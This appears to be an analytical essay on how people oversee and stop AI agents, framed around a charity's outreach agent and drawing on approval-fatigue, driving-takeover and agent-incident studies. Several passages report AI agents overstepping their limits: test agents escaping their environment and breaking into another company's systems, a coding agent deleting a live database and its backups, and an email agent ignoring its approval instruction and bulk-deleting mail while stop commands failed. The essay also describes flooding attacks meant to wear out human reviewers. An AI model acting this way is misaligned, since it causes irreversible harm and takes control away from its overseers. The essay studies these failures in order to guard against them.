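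Approval fatigue is a separate problem, where people stop paying attention because they have already approved so many requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The experiment is more worrying because testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

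Fatigue also leads people to remove the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to their files.

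People may not realise that their attention has lapsed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. They could describe overseeing it less, but often did not notice this as it happened. The charity therefore can't rely on the manager to report that she has stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work, so a deployer should not treat it as evidence of growing trust.

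These findings imply that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled a reviewer who tires as requests increase. As a larger share of actions went to the reviewer, safety in the model rose at first, then fell.

The reason is easy to see with invented numbers. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer, and *c* the share of those that she catches. She stops *s* × *c* of all harmful actions. If she sees every action but is so tired that she catches only 5% of the harmful ones, she stops 5%. If a filter sends her fewer requests, including 60% of the harmful ones, and she catches 17% of those, she stops about 10% of the total. If the filter sends her nothing, she stops none.

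Turan assumes a mathematical form for reviewer fatigue rather than measuring it in real people, so deployers cannot use the model to find the best point. A filter also needs a definition of risk, and reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for Turan agreed only moderately on which were risky. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Automatic reviewers

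Developers of coding agents have responded by having software do most of the reviewing. In Anthropic's test on the same dangerous commands, its automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. People had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and had blocked only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen which form of approval to use and an AI model graded the harm.

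Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a similar reviewer. According to the company's figures in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption for the user. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer method without asking anyone. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses, so their figures are evidence that it interrupts users less, but not that it protects them better.

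These results seriously challenge the view that a person should approve everything, at least for code, but they are harder to apply to outreach. A coding reviewer can recognise a command that deletes a database, but whether a joke will hurt a grieving supporter depends on facts that may not be in the agent's files. Most outreach is also irreversible and aimed at outsiders, and Anthropic's reviewer is meant to block such actions. If the software approved the false accusation, the landlord would still want to know who at the charity had decided to publish it.

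### Fewer and better-explained approvals

Supporters of human approval can reply that these experiments mostly test bad prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. It describes several alternatives, including asking the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's figures give some support to approving whole plans, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. The gap shows that people engage with plans, but it does not show that they catch dangers, because they may often reject a plan simply to get a different approach.

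Hossain and colleagues directly tested the effect of better explanations. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name in the request are all acceptable, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

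Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of this history. The last two groups saw the same facts, but one saw them in the consequence-based prompt, which also quoted the user's restriction, stated the combined effect of the agent's steps and linked this statement to the evidence.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
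| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence-based prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals but took about twice as much time. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether organising those facts around consequences helped further. After adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Participants made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement would last until the hundredth request.

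Even the best prompt let almost a quarter of the unsafe requests through. It also relies on software to work out the consequences. When Hossain and colleagues tested that software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no useful warning about the rest.

The evidence that fewer prompts help is less encouraging. In a second group in Yan's study, an AI model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. People approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 40.3% in the group that had to decide everything. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, received about 11 prompts each, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Some of this group was recruited later, and its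 members saw different prompts depending on their rules, so the rules may not have caused the higher rate. Still, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten or eleven did not make people careful. A reduction might matter more when people would otherwise get hundreds of prompts.

Choosing the right reviewer may also help. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of the bias. Many of the remaining studies used online workers with no stake in the result. This favours having the outreach manager approve posts, since she knows the supporters and will have to deal with their complaints.

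The charity could also protect her attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests limiting reviewers' workload, removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, adding friction so that reviewers cannot approve by reflex, and monitoring whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire. These remedies are plausible, and a small charity could adopt most of them without new software.

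### What the charity would have to approve

Under the strictest version of this view, the agent could read the web and write drafts on its own, but it would have to wait for the manager before doing anything else. The numbers below are invented for a busy but ordinary day on which the charity also sends its weekly mailing.

| Action | Requests per day |
|---|---|
| Publishing new posts | 2 |
| Replying to comments | 40 |
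| Emailing all supporters | 1 |
| Starting an advertisement or changing its budget | 2 |
| Deleting posts or supporter records | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** |

People in Yan's study who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed the manager would finish in under seven minutes, but she would probably miss a lot. At 33 seconds per decision, the time people took with the consequence-based prompt, she would need about 28 minutes. She should spend longer on the mailing, so that she can read all of it and check its facts.

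Half an hour a day is manageable. The bigger problems are that the requests would arrive throughout the day and that, after about 50 requests, Anthropic's testers were catching only one dangerous command in 20.

The charity could reduce the load by using the severity and reversibility of each action to decide which steps are consequential. Suppose it lets the agent answer 30 routine questions with wording that staff have already approved, and groups the five deletions into one request. The manager would then have 16 decisions to make, which would take about nine minutes plus the time for the mailing. She would still see every new post, every reply to an angry or grieving supporter, and any message that names a private person.

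The average workload understates how much reviewing people would have to do on the days that matter most. If a newspaper criticised the charity and 400 people commented, approving a separate reply to each would take more than three and a half hours, just when a careless answer could do the most damage. Turan describes a flooding attack, in which someone deliberately generates so many requests that a tired reviewer approves a malicious one. A stranger could attempt this at the charity by posting hundreds of comments that need an answer.

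## How quickly people take back control from machines

Unless a person approves every step, someone has to take over when an agent goes wrong. Researchers have studied such takeovers for much longer in control rooms and cars than online, and their results show what slows people down.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of automated plants often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens, and automation makes people worse at both jobs.

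Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few small actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a beginner again. She may also be unable to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or she has misjudged her correction. People mostly have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

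The operator also knows little about what is happening now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time and must act on very little information.

Telling operators to watch more closely doesn't solve the problem, because Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control.

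Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. She thinks people can't usefully help stop failures that develop within a few seconds, so these need a reliable automatic response.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and does not measure how much slower an unpractised operator becomes, but it describes the charity's situation well. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's blog post, applies the argument to office work that agents do while a person monitors them. If the outreach manager lets the agent answer every comment for a year, she will lose touch with what upsets supporters, which she will need to know when the agent offends them. Answering some comments herself each week would be her equivalent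 of an operator running the plant by hand.

### How soon drivers react

Most of the measurements come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from when the car asks the driver to take over, or a critical event appears on the road, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The meta-analysis includes 520 average times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

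The table shows how much various conditions changed the mean within the same study.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the driver has to act | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 seconds slower |
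| Takeover that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference.

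Drivers given more time may take over more slowly because they are being careful, so the first row doesn't necessarily mean that extra time is harmful. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. The longest average takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown. Some of the fastest responses in other studies involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

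These averages also exclude drivers who never responded, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish how much time is safe.

### Taking over without an emergency

Most of these experiments put drivers in some danger, which makes people hurry. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied ordinary handovers, such as the one before leaving a motorway. In a driving simulator, 26 people either monitored the automated system or read a newspaper. They took longer to resume control when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

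The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take back control. In it, Stanton argues that designers should accommodate the whole range instead of relying on the mean or median. Eriksson warns that allowing only seven seconds in a routine handover could make drivers swerve or brake harshly, creating a hazard where there was none.

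*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 simulator drivers with 12 people driving a Tesla on British motorways. The Tesla drivers resumed control faster, with a median time of 3.08 seconds compared with 4.56 seconds in the simulator. The slowest times were 15.41 seconds on the road and 25.75 seconds in the simulator. The road may not explain the whole difference, because the Tesla drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them. They could also switch off the automation by braking or steering, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet.

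Both groups also received a request every 30 to 45 seconds to change modes, so nobody had been away from the task for long. The outreach manager may go three weeks without having to correct the agent, then get an urgent message while she is shopping.

Reaction times recorded by companies have a similar limitation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with mean reaction times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues note that Google's average of 0.84 seconds came from professional test drivers. These drivers are paid to expect failures, unlike a charity employee with other work to do.

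### From first reaction to stable control

A driver may touch the brake before understanding the situation. Using data from two simulator experiments, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over for their speed and steering to settle. Their heart rate and skin conductance, which are signs of stress, took longer to settle.

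Gruden and colleagues also describe experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully able to drive. The mean times in three studies were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study they cite, about a quarter of drivers still had trouble staying in their lane more than five minutes after taking over. Some drivers in Gruden's earlier work pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision, so a study that timed only the first reaction would have counted these as successful takeovers.

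Having plenty of time to take back control doesn't completely prevent delays or unsteady driving. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018), 29 people overtook slower vehicles in a simulator, sometimes driving manually throughout and sometimes having to switch off the automation before changing lanes. After using automation, they waited about a second longer to signal and kept a less steady speed and position, even though nothing forced them to rush. The difference in lane position was small.

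*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Lu Feng, 2026) distinguishes between four things that develop at different speeds: looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car. If a car asks a driver to look up from a film, she may glance at the road and say "I'm ready" just to be cooperative. Taking her at her word would be a mistake, and deployers of online agents can make the same one by treating a tap on "acknowledge" as proof that a manager has understood an alert.

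### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much warning a car should give. They define the time budget, which is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit, as follows:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the extra time that lets a driver steady the car and deal with the hazard. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten studies that recommended a budget. Drivers therefore needed, in total, more than three times the takeover time. The recommended budgets varied from 5 to 15 seconds because the studies used different drivers, traffic and standards of success.

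A longer warning is not always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adjusting the warning to match. This is promising, but the system must make its prediction before the driver responds, and researchers have not yet established how large the buffer should be in each situation.

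*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time and displays in the driver's line of sight with a 14.8% reduction. But an alert helps only if it arrives early enough. When engineers tested two real cars for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), the alerts came only about half a second before the cars left their lane. Almost none of the drivers in the earlier studies could have reacted in time.

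Regulators also have to decide how long a car should wait for a driver who doesn't respond. Slides by Alexander Eriksson quote a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, under which the car waits at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins a manoeuvre to reduce the danger. The slowest drivers in the Southampton simulator would not yet have taken back control by then.

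### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

Bainbridge's argument predicts that more automation improves ordinary performance but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested it in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation increased, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse after a failure.

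The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. For the charity, that would be the move from having an agent summarise a critical news story to letting it decide how to reply. A manager who chooses the reply herself must think about the story. If the agent chooses, she can go for weeks without thinking about such stories, and will have more to catch up on when a reply causes trouble.

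Many of the experiments behind this finding used simplified tasks and people who were not professional operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Highly trained professionals working in a crew may have ways to keep track of a plant that students in a laboratory lack. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the research had not properly tested the effect.

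The disagreement matters less to a small charity than to a power station. The charity's manager has no crew, no simulator and no licence to renew, so she is more like the laboratory participants than the nuclear operators. The charity should expect some loss of skill, though nobody can predict from these experiments how much.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Cars and control rooms have instruments designed for taking over from the machine. Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, had no equivalent on 1 August 2012, when its software began buying and selling shares by mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in a 2013 order against the firm.

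The faulty program was a router, which received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to the market. It ran on eight servers. The mistake had several parts, some of them years old:

1. Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold. Power Peg could then no longer tell when to stop, and nobody retested it.
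3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused a setting, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg.

The first warning came before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

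Trading began at 9:30. The router processed 212 customer orders on the faulty server. It kept trading after those orders were complete, sending out millions of smaller ones. Over about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million.

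Staff were at work throughout and soon knew that something was wrong, but they could not tell what. They had to watch Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions themselves, because it gave no automatic warning about the firm's exposure. The firm had no written procedure for this kind of incident, so technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router continued trading.

The technicians made the problem worse in one attempt to fix it, when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The flag on incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well. The technicians did not yet understand how the old and new code interacted, but removing the new code was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had begun on its first day and undoing a recent change is a common way to fix software.

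In the terms used for drivers, Knight's staff reacted long before they regained stable control. Reacting faster would have saved little if they had still made the same wrong repair. They needed a way to stop the orders without first finding the cause, and an automatic limit on the firm's losses.

Knight's router followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, and the harm was financial and easy to count. The case still resembles an online agent's work more than motorway driving does, because the software acted through other people's systems, much faster than anyone could read, and its actions looked like ordinary trades.

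### From the driver's seat to the outreach desk

The driving studies measure time from when an alarm sounds or a hazard appears. The driver is already in her seat with the controls in front of her, and she can see nearly everything she needs to know through the windscreen. The deployer of an online agent may get no alarm. By the time she discovers a harmful action, it may be hours old, and the agent may have taken many more actions based on the same error.

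Suppose the charity's agent misreads a news story and publishes a post falsely accusing a landlord of fraud. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent publishes the post |
| 11:20 | The manager reads a complaint from the landlord's daughter |
| 11:22 | She pauses the agent |
| 11:50 | She finishes reading its log and finds the same claim in 14 replies and a draft email |
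| 12:10 | The director agrees to delete everything and publish a correction |
| 12:20 | The last reply is gone and the correction is online |

A takeover study would record the two minutes from the complaint to the pause, but the intervention time is 200 minutes. If the manager had paused the agent as soon as the complaint arrived, it would still have been 198. A notification at 9:05 would have helped far more, provided something had detected the error. The average of 2.72 seconds, or any multiple of it, is therefore no guide to how fast a deployer can act online. The 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators spent getting a feel for the plant is a better comparison for the time spent on the log, though it comes from a different kind of work.

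The manager can often pause an agent before investigating what went wrong, whereas a driver can't stop in the middle lane to do the same. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and causes little disruption, which is usually true of an outreach agent. Pausing is harder halfway through a mailing, because 2,500 supporters may have received a message that the other 2,500 have not.

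The factors that slow drivers probably slow the manager too, although drivers' response times don't apply to her. She will respond sooner to a phone call than to a silent badge on an app, sooner if she has taken over before, and later if she is absorbed in something else. Her slowest response matters more than her average one, because an agent can fail on a Saturday night as easily as on a Tuesday morning.

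The charity can measure these times with drills. A few times a year, the director could have the agent publish a harmless mistake on a private test account, without telling the manager when. The manager would have to notice it, stop the agent, find everything it had done since and put it right. The director would record when each stage ended. Five drills would not reveal the worst case, but they would show whether the manager still knows the password and give her some of the practice she has lost by leaving the work to the agent.

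## How much time online agents leave for people to step in

The charity's drills would measure how long the outreach manager takes to stop the agent and correct its mistakes. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the agent acts, how soon its actions cause harm, and how often someone checks on it.

### Four conditions for timely intervention

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies research on industrial accidents to AI systems. It names four conditions that determine how likely people are to step in before a malfunction becomes an accident, and gives a scale for each.

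| Condition | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long an output takes to have a significant effect | Order of magnitude: seconds, minutes, hours, days |
| Observability | How well people can see what is happening inside the system | 0 (a black box) to 5 (trivial to understand) |
| Human attention | How much someone checks the system when nothing seems wrong | Hours per day or, without regular monitoring, the time between checks |
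| Correctability | How easily an operator can deal with a failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) |

The conditions must all hold for a person to step in. If a misleading post takes a day to spread, the manager has a day to delete it, but only if she looks at the account and can tell that the post is wrong.

Williams and Yampolskiy recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring protocol if the delay is very small and either observability or attention is poor, unless the effects are trivial. The charity's posts reach readers within seconds and the manager might check them every four hours, so posting needs extra oversight. Replies that give the opening hours probably don't need it because their effects are trivial.

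The rule has no thresholds for "very small" or "poor". A deployer could make it more precise by comparing the delay with the time between checks. If a post causes harm within an hour and the checks are four hours apart, most mistakes will do harm before anyone looks.

Williams and Yampolskiy rate correctability as high if people can switch the AI off without disrupting anything, but also if they can easily correct the failure. The charity should rate these two separately. Its agent would score 5 on the first, since staff can run the outreach without it for a week, but close to 0 on the second if it sent a bad mailing. Where correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that doesn't use AI.

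They demonstrate the scales on cases such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but don't test whether the ratings predict accidents.

### Counting the posts that get through

With a few numbers, the charity can estimate how much an agent will do before anyone stops it. Intervention time is a sum:

intervention time = noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping

The agent keeps working in the meantime, so:

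actions completed = rate of action × intervention time

Suppose the agent publishes six posts an hour and the manager checks it every four hours. A fault can begin at any point between checks, so on average two hours pass before she notices it. If she then needs 15 minutes to understand the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, the average intervention time is 2.25 hours. The agent publishes about 13 or 14 more posts in that time (6 × 2.25 = 13.5). In the worst case, the fault begins right after a check and the agent publishes 25 or 26.

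| Arrangement | Average time to notice | Time to respond | Further posts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six posts an hour, checked every four hours | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 13.5 |
| Same, but the manager responds faster | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 12.5 |
| Same, but she checks every hour | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 4.5 |
| Same, but the agent posts once an hour | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 2.25 |
| Same, but an alert reaches her in five minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 |
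| Same, but nobody checks for 15 hours overnight | 7.5 hours | 15 minutes | 46.5 |

Responding three times as fast prevents only one post, because most of the delay comes from noticing the problem. Training a charity's manager to react quickly therefore helps little if nobody watches the agent overnight.

The better arrangements have drawbacks. Hourly checks take four times as many visits, and people's attention drifts when they find nothing wrong on nearly every visit. An agent that posts once an hour can't keep up with a busy comment thread. An alert helps only with faults that software can detect. If software detects half of all faults and the manager finds the rest at her usual checks, the average is nearly eight posts, halfway between 2 and 13.5.

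The calculation also assumes that the manager spots the fault the first time she looks. Suppose instead that she has a probability *p* of spotting it at each check. She will need 1/*p* checks on average. The first comes after half an interval, on average, and each later one adds a full interval, which gives:

average time to notice = interval × (1/*p* − 1/2)

If she misses the fault half the time, *p* is 1/2 and the average time to notice is 4 × 1.5 = 6 hours. After the further 15 minutes it takes her to respond, 37 or 38 posts have gone out. A fault that is hard to see, such as a plausible but false claim, can therefore do much more damage than an obvious one under the same schedule.

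Some of these posts may still be worth deleting. If deleting a post within an hour prevents most of its harm, a manager who deletes everything after 2.25 hours is in time for the last six posts but too late for the seven or eight from the first 1.25 hours.

### Why a mailing leaves almost no time

An email to 5,000 supporters is a single action for the agent, so the number of actions doesn't show how much harm the agent can do. If the charity's email service delivers 1,000 messages a minute, the whole mailing goes out in five minutes.

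The first sign of trouble will probably be a reply from a supporter. If it arrives after three minutes and the manager takes 15 minutes to respond, she tries to stop the mailing 13 minutes after the last message went out. Even if she is watching and needs only one minute, 1,000 people already have the email. Checking every hour instead of every four makes no difference, because a person has to find the mistake before the agent sends the mailing.

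### Understanding the problem and deciding to act

People don't have to complete the four steps in order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the steps may overlap and that nobody needs a full explanation before stepping in.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face had waited to learn the source, it would have intervened days later.

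Deciding when to step in is harder when an agent is doing an ordinary task badly. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained people read the same record of a coding agent's 56 actions, with the same written guidance, and marked where they would intervene. Their agreement score was 0.047, barely better than chance. They agreed no better on what kind of intervention to make. The study used only one record, and a false accusation is easier to recognise than a poor debugging strategy. But if careful readers disagree this much, developers have no reliable set of correct answers for training an automatic alarm. The charity would do better to write down a few definite triggers, such as any post that names a private person.

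People may also notice a problem but not press a working stop button. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although the stop button was marked and anyone could press it. He died ten days later. Perez argues that stopping a machine depends not only on the button but also on who has the authority to stop it and what evidence justifies doing so. A volunteer who sees a cruel post on a Saturday should already know that she may pause the agent without asking the director.

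### A study of 695 incidents

To see how agents fail in practice, Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The researchers searched the 3,754 records that the collections held in June 2026 for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 records. They then checked each record against the news reports it linked to and excluded 255, for instance because the system was not an agent or nothing had gone wrong.

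An incident counted as low-autonomy if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high-autonomy if the agent led the work while the user only delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. The study derived 12 failure modes from the incidents themselves, and one incident can have several. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed well, with agreement scores of 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

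| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
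| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
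| No effective repair | People can't undo the action or put the harm right | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent gradually moves away from its intended role | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

The share of incidents with "no timely intervention" differs most between the two groups, at 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. In one case, a coding agent working in the Cursor editor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Most drivers in simulators can react within that time, but they have an alarm to alert them and a brake pedal to stop the car.

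"Intervention or handoff failure" appears in 42 incidents, not all of which involve a failure to shut a system down. In one that does, an Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Many of the 25 low-autonomy incidents are different, such as one in which a companion chatbot continued making sexual advances after users objected.

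"No effective repair" also appears in 42 incidents. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed someone from a waiting list and then could not restore their place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user, so they had no way to intervene.

Undetected failures are more common than any of these three, with 152 cases. This is consistent with the calculation, in which noticing a failure takes up most of the time. However, many were errors in finished documents that a person could have checked, such as the invented references in a consultancy's report to the Australian government.

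Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails, because all 12 failure modes appear at both autonomy levels. This goes further than the evidence, since a failure mode found at both levels could still be more likely at one, and nobody knows how many agents ran at each level without incident. The study also can't show how much approval gates help, because it counts agents as high-autonomy whether their users approve a plan in advance or only read a summary afterwards.

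### What incident records leave out

Incident collections depend heavily on the press, and journalists write about severe, surprising and English-language cases. If the charity's manager deletes a bad post after two minutes, no newspaper will report it. The collections therefore contain few successful interventions, so nobody can use them to calculate how often people intervene in time.

The comparison between low and high autonomy has other gaps. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so newer products and different reporting may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that more than 200 are missing overall. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes.

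Neither collection records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. This is the most serious gap for measuring intervention time.

Perez examined the same kind of records to see whether anyone had stopped the system. Two language models from different companies independently coded about 1,400 incidents, of which Perez kept 1,213. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, Perez also looked at what was missing. For agents, this was mostly the technical means to stop them, while for informational, economic and societal harms it was mostly legal or institutional authority. The charity's agent belongs to both groups because its likely harms are mostly informational, so it may need both a better stop control and clearer rules about who can order a correction.

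A few well-documented cases give a closer view of which step failed.

### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. This setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Her real inbox was much larger. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox filled the agent's context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once. The agent then compressed its earlier text to make room, a process called compaction, but lost the instruction to wait and began deleting emails in bulk.

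Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided to stop the agent while it was still working. The messages she sent from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut down its processes. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by then.

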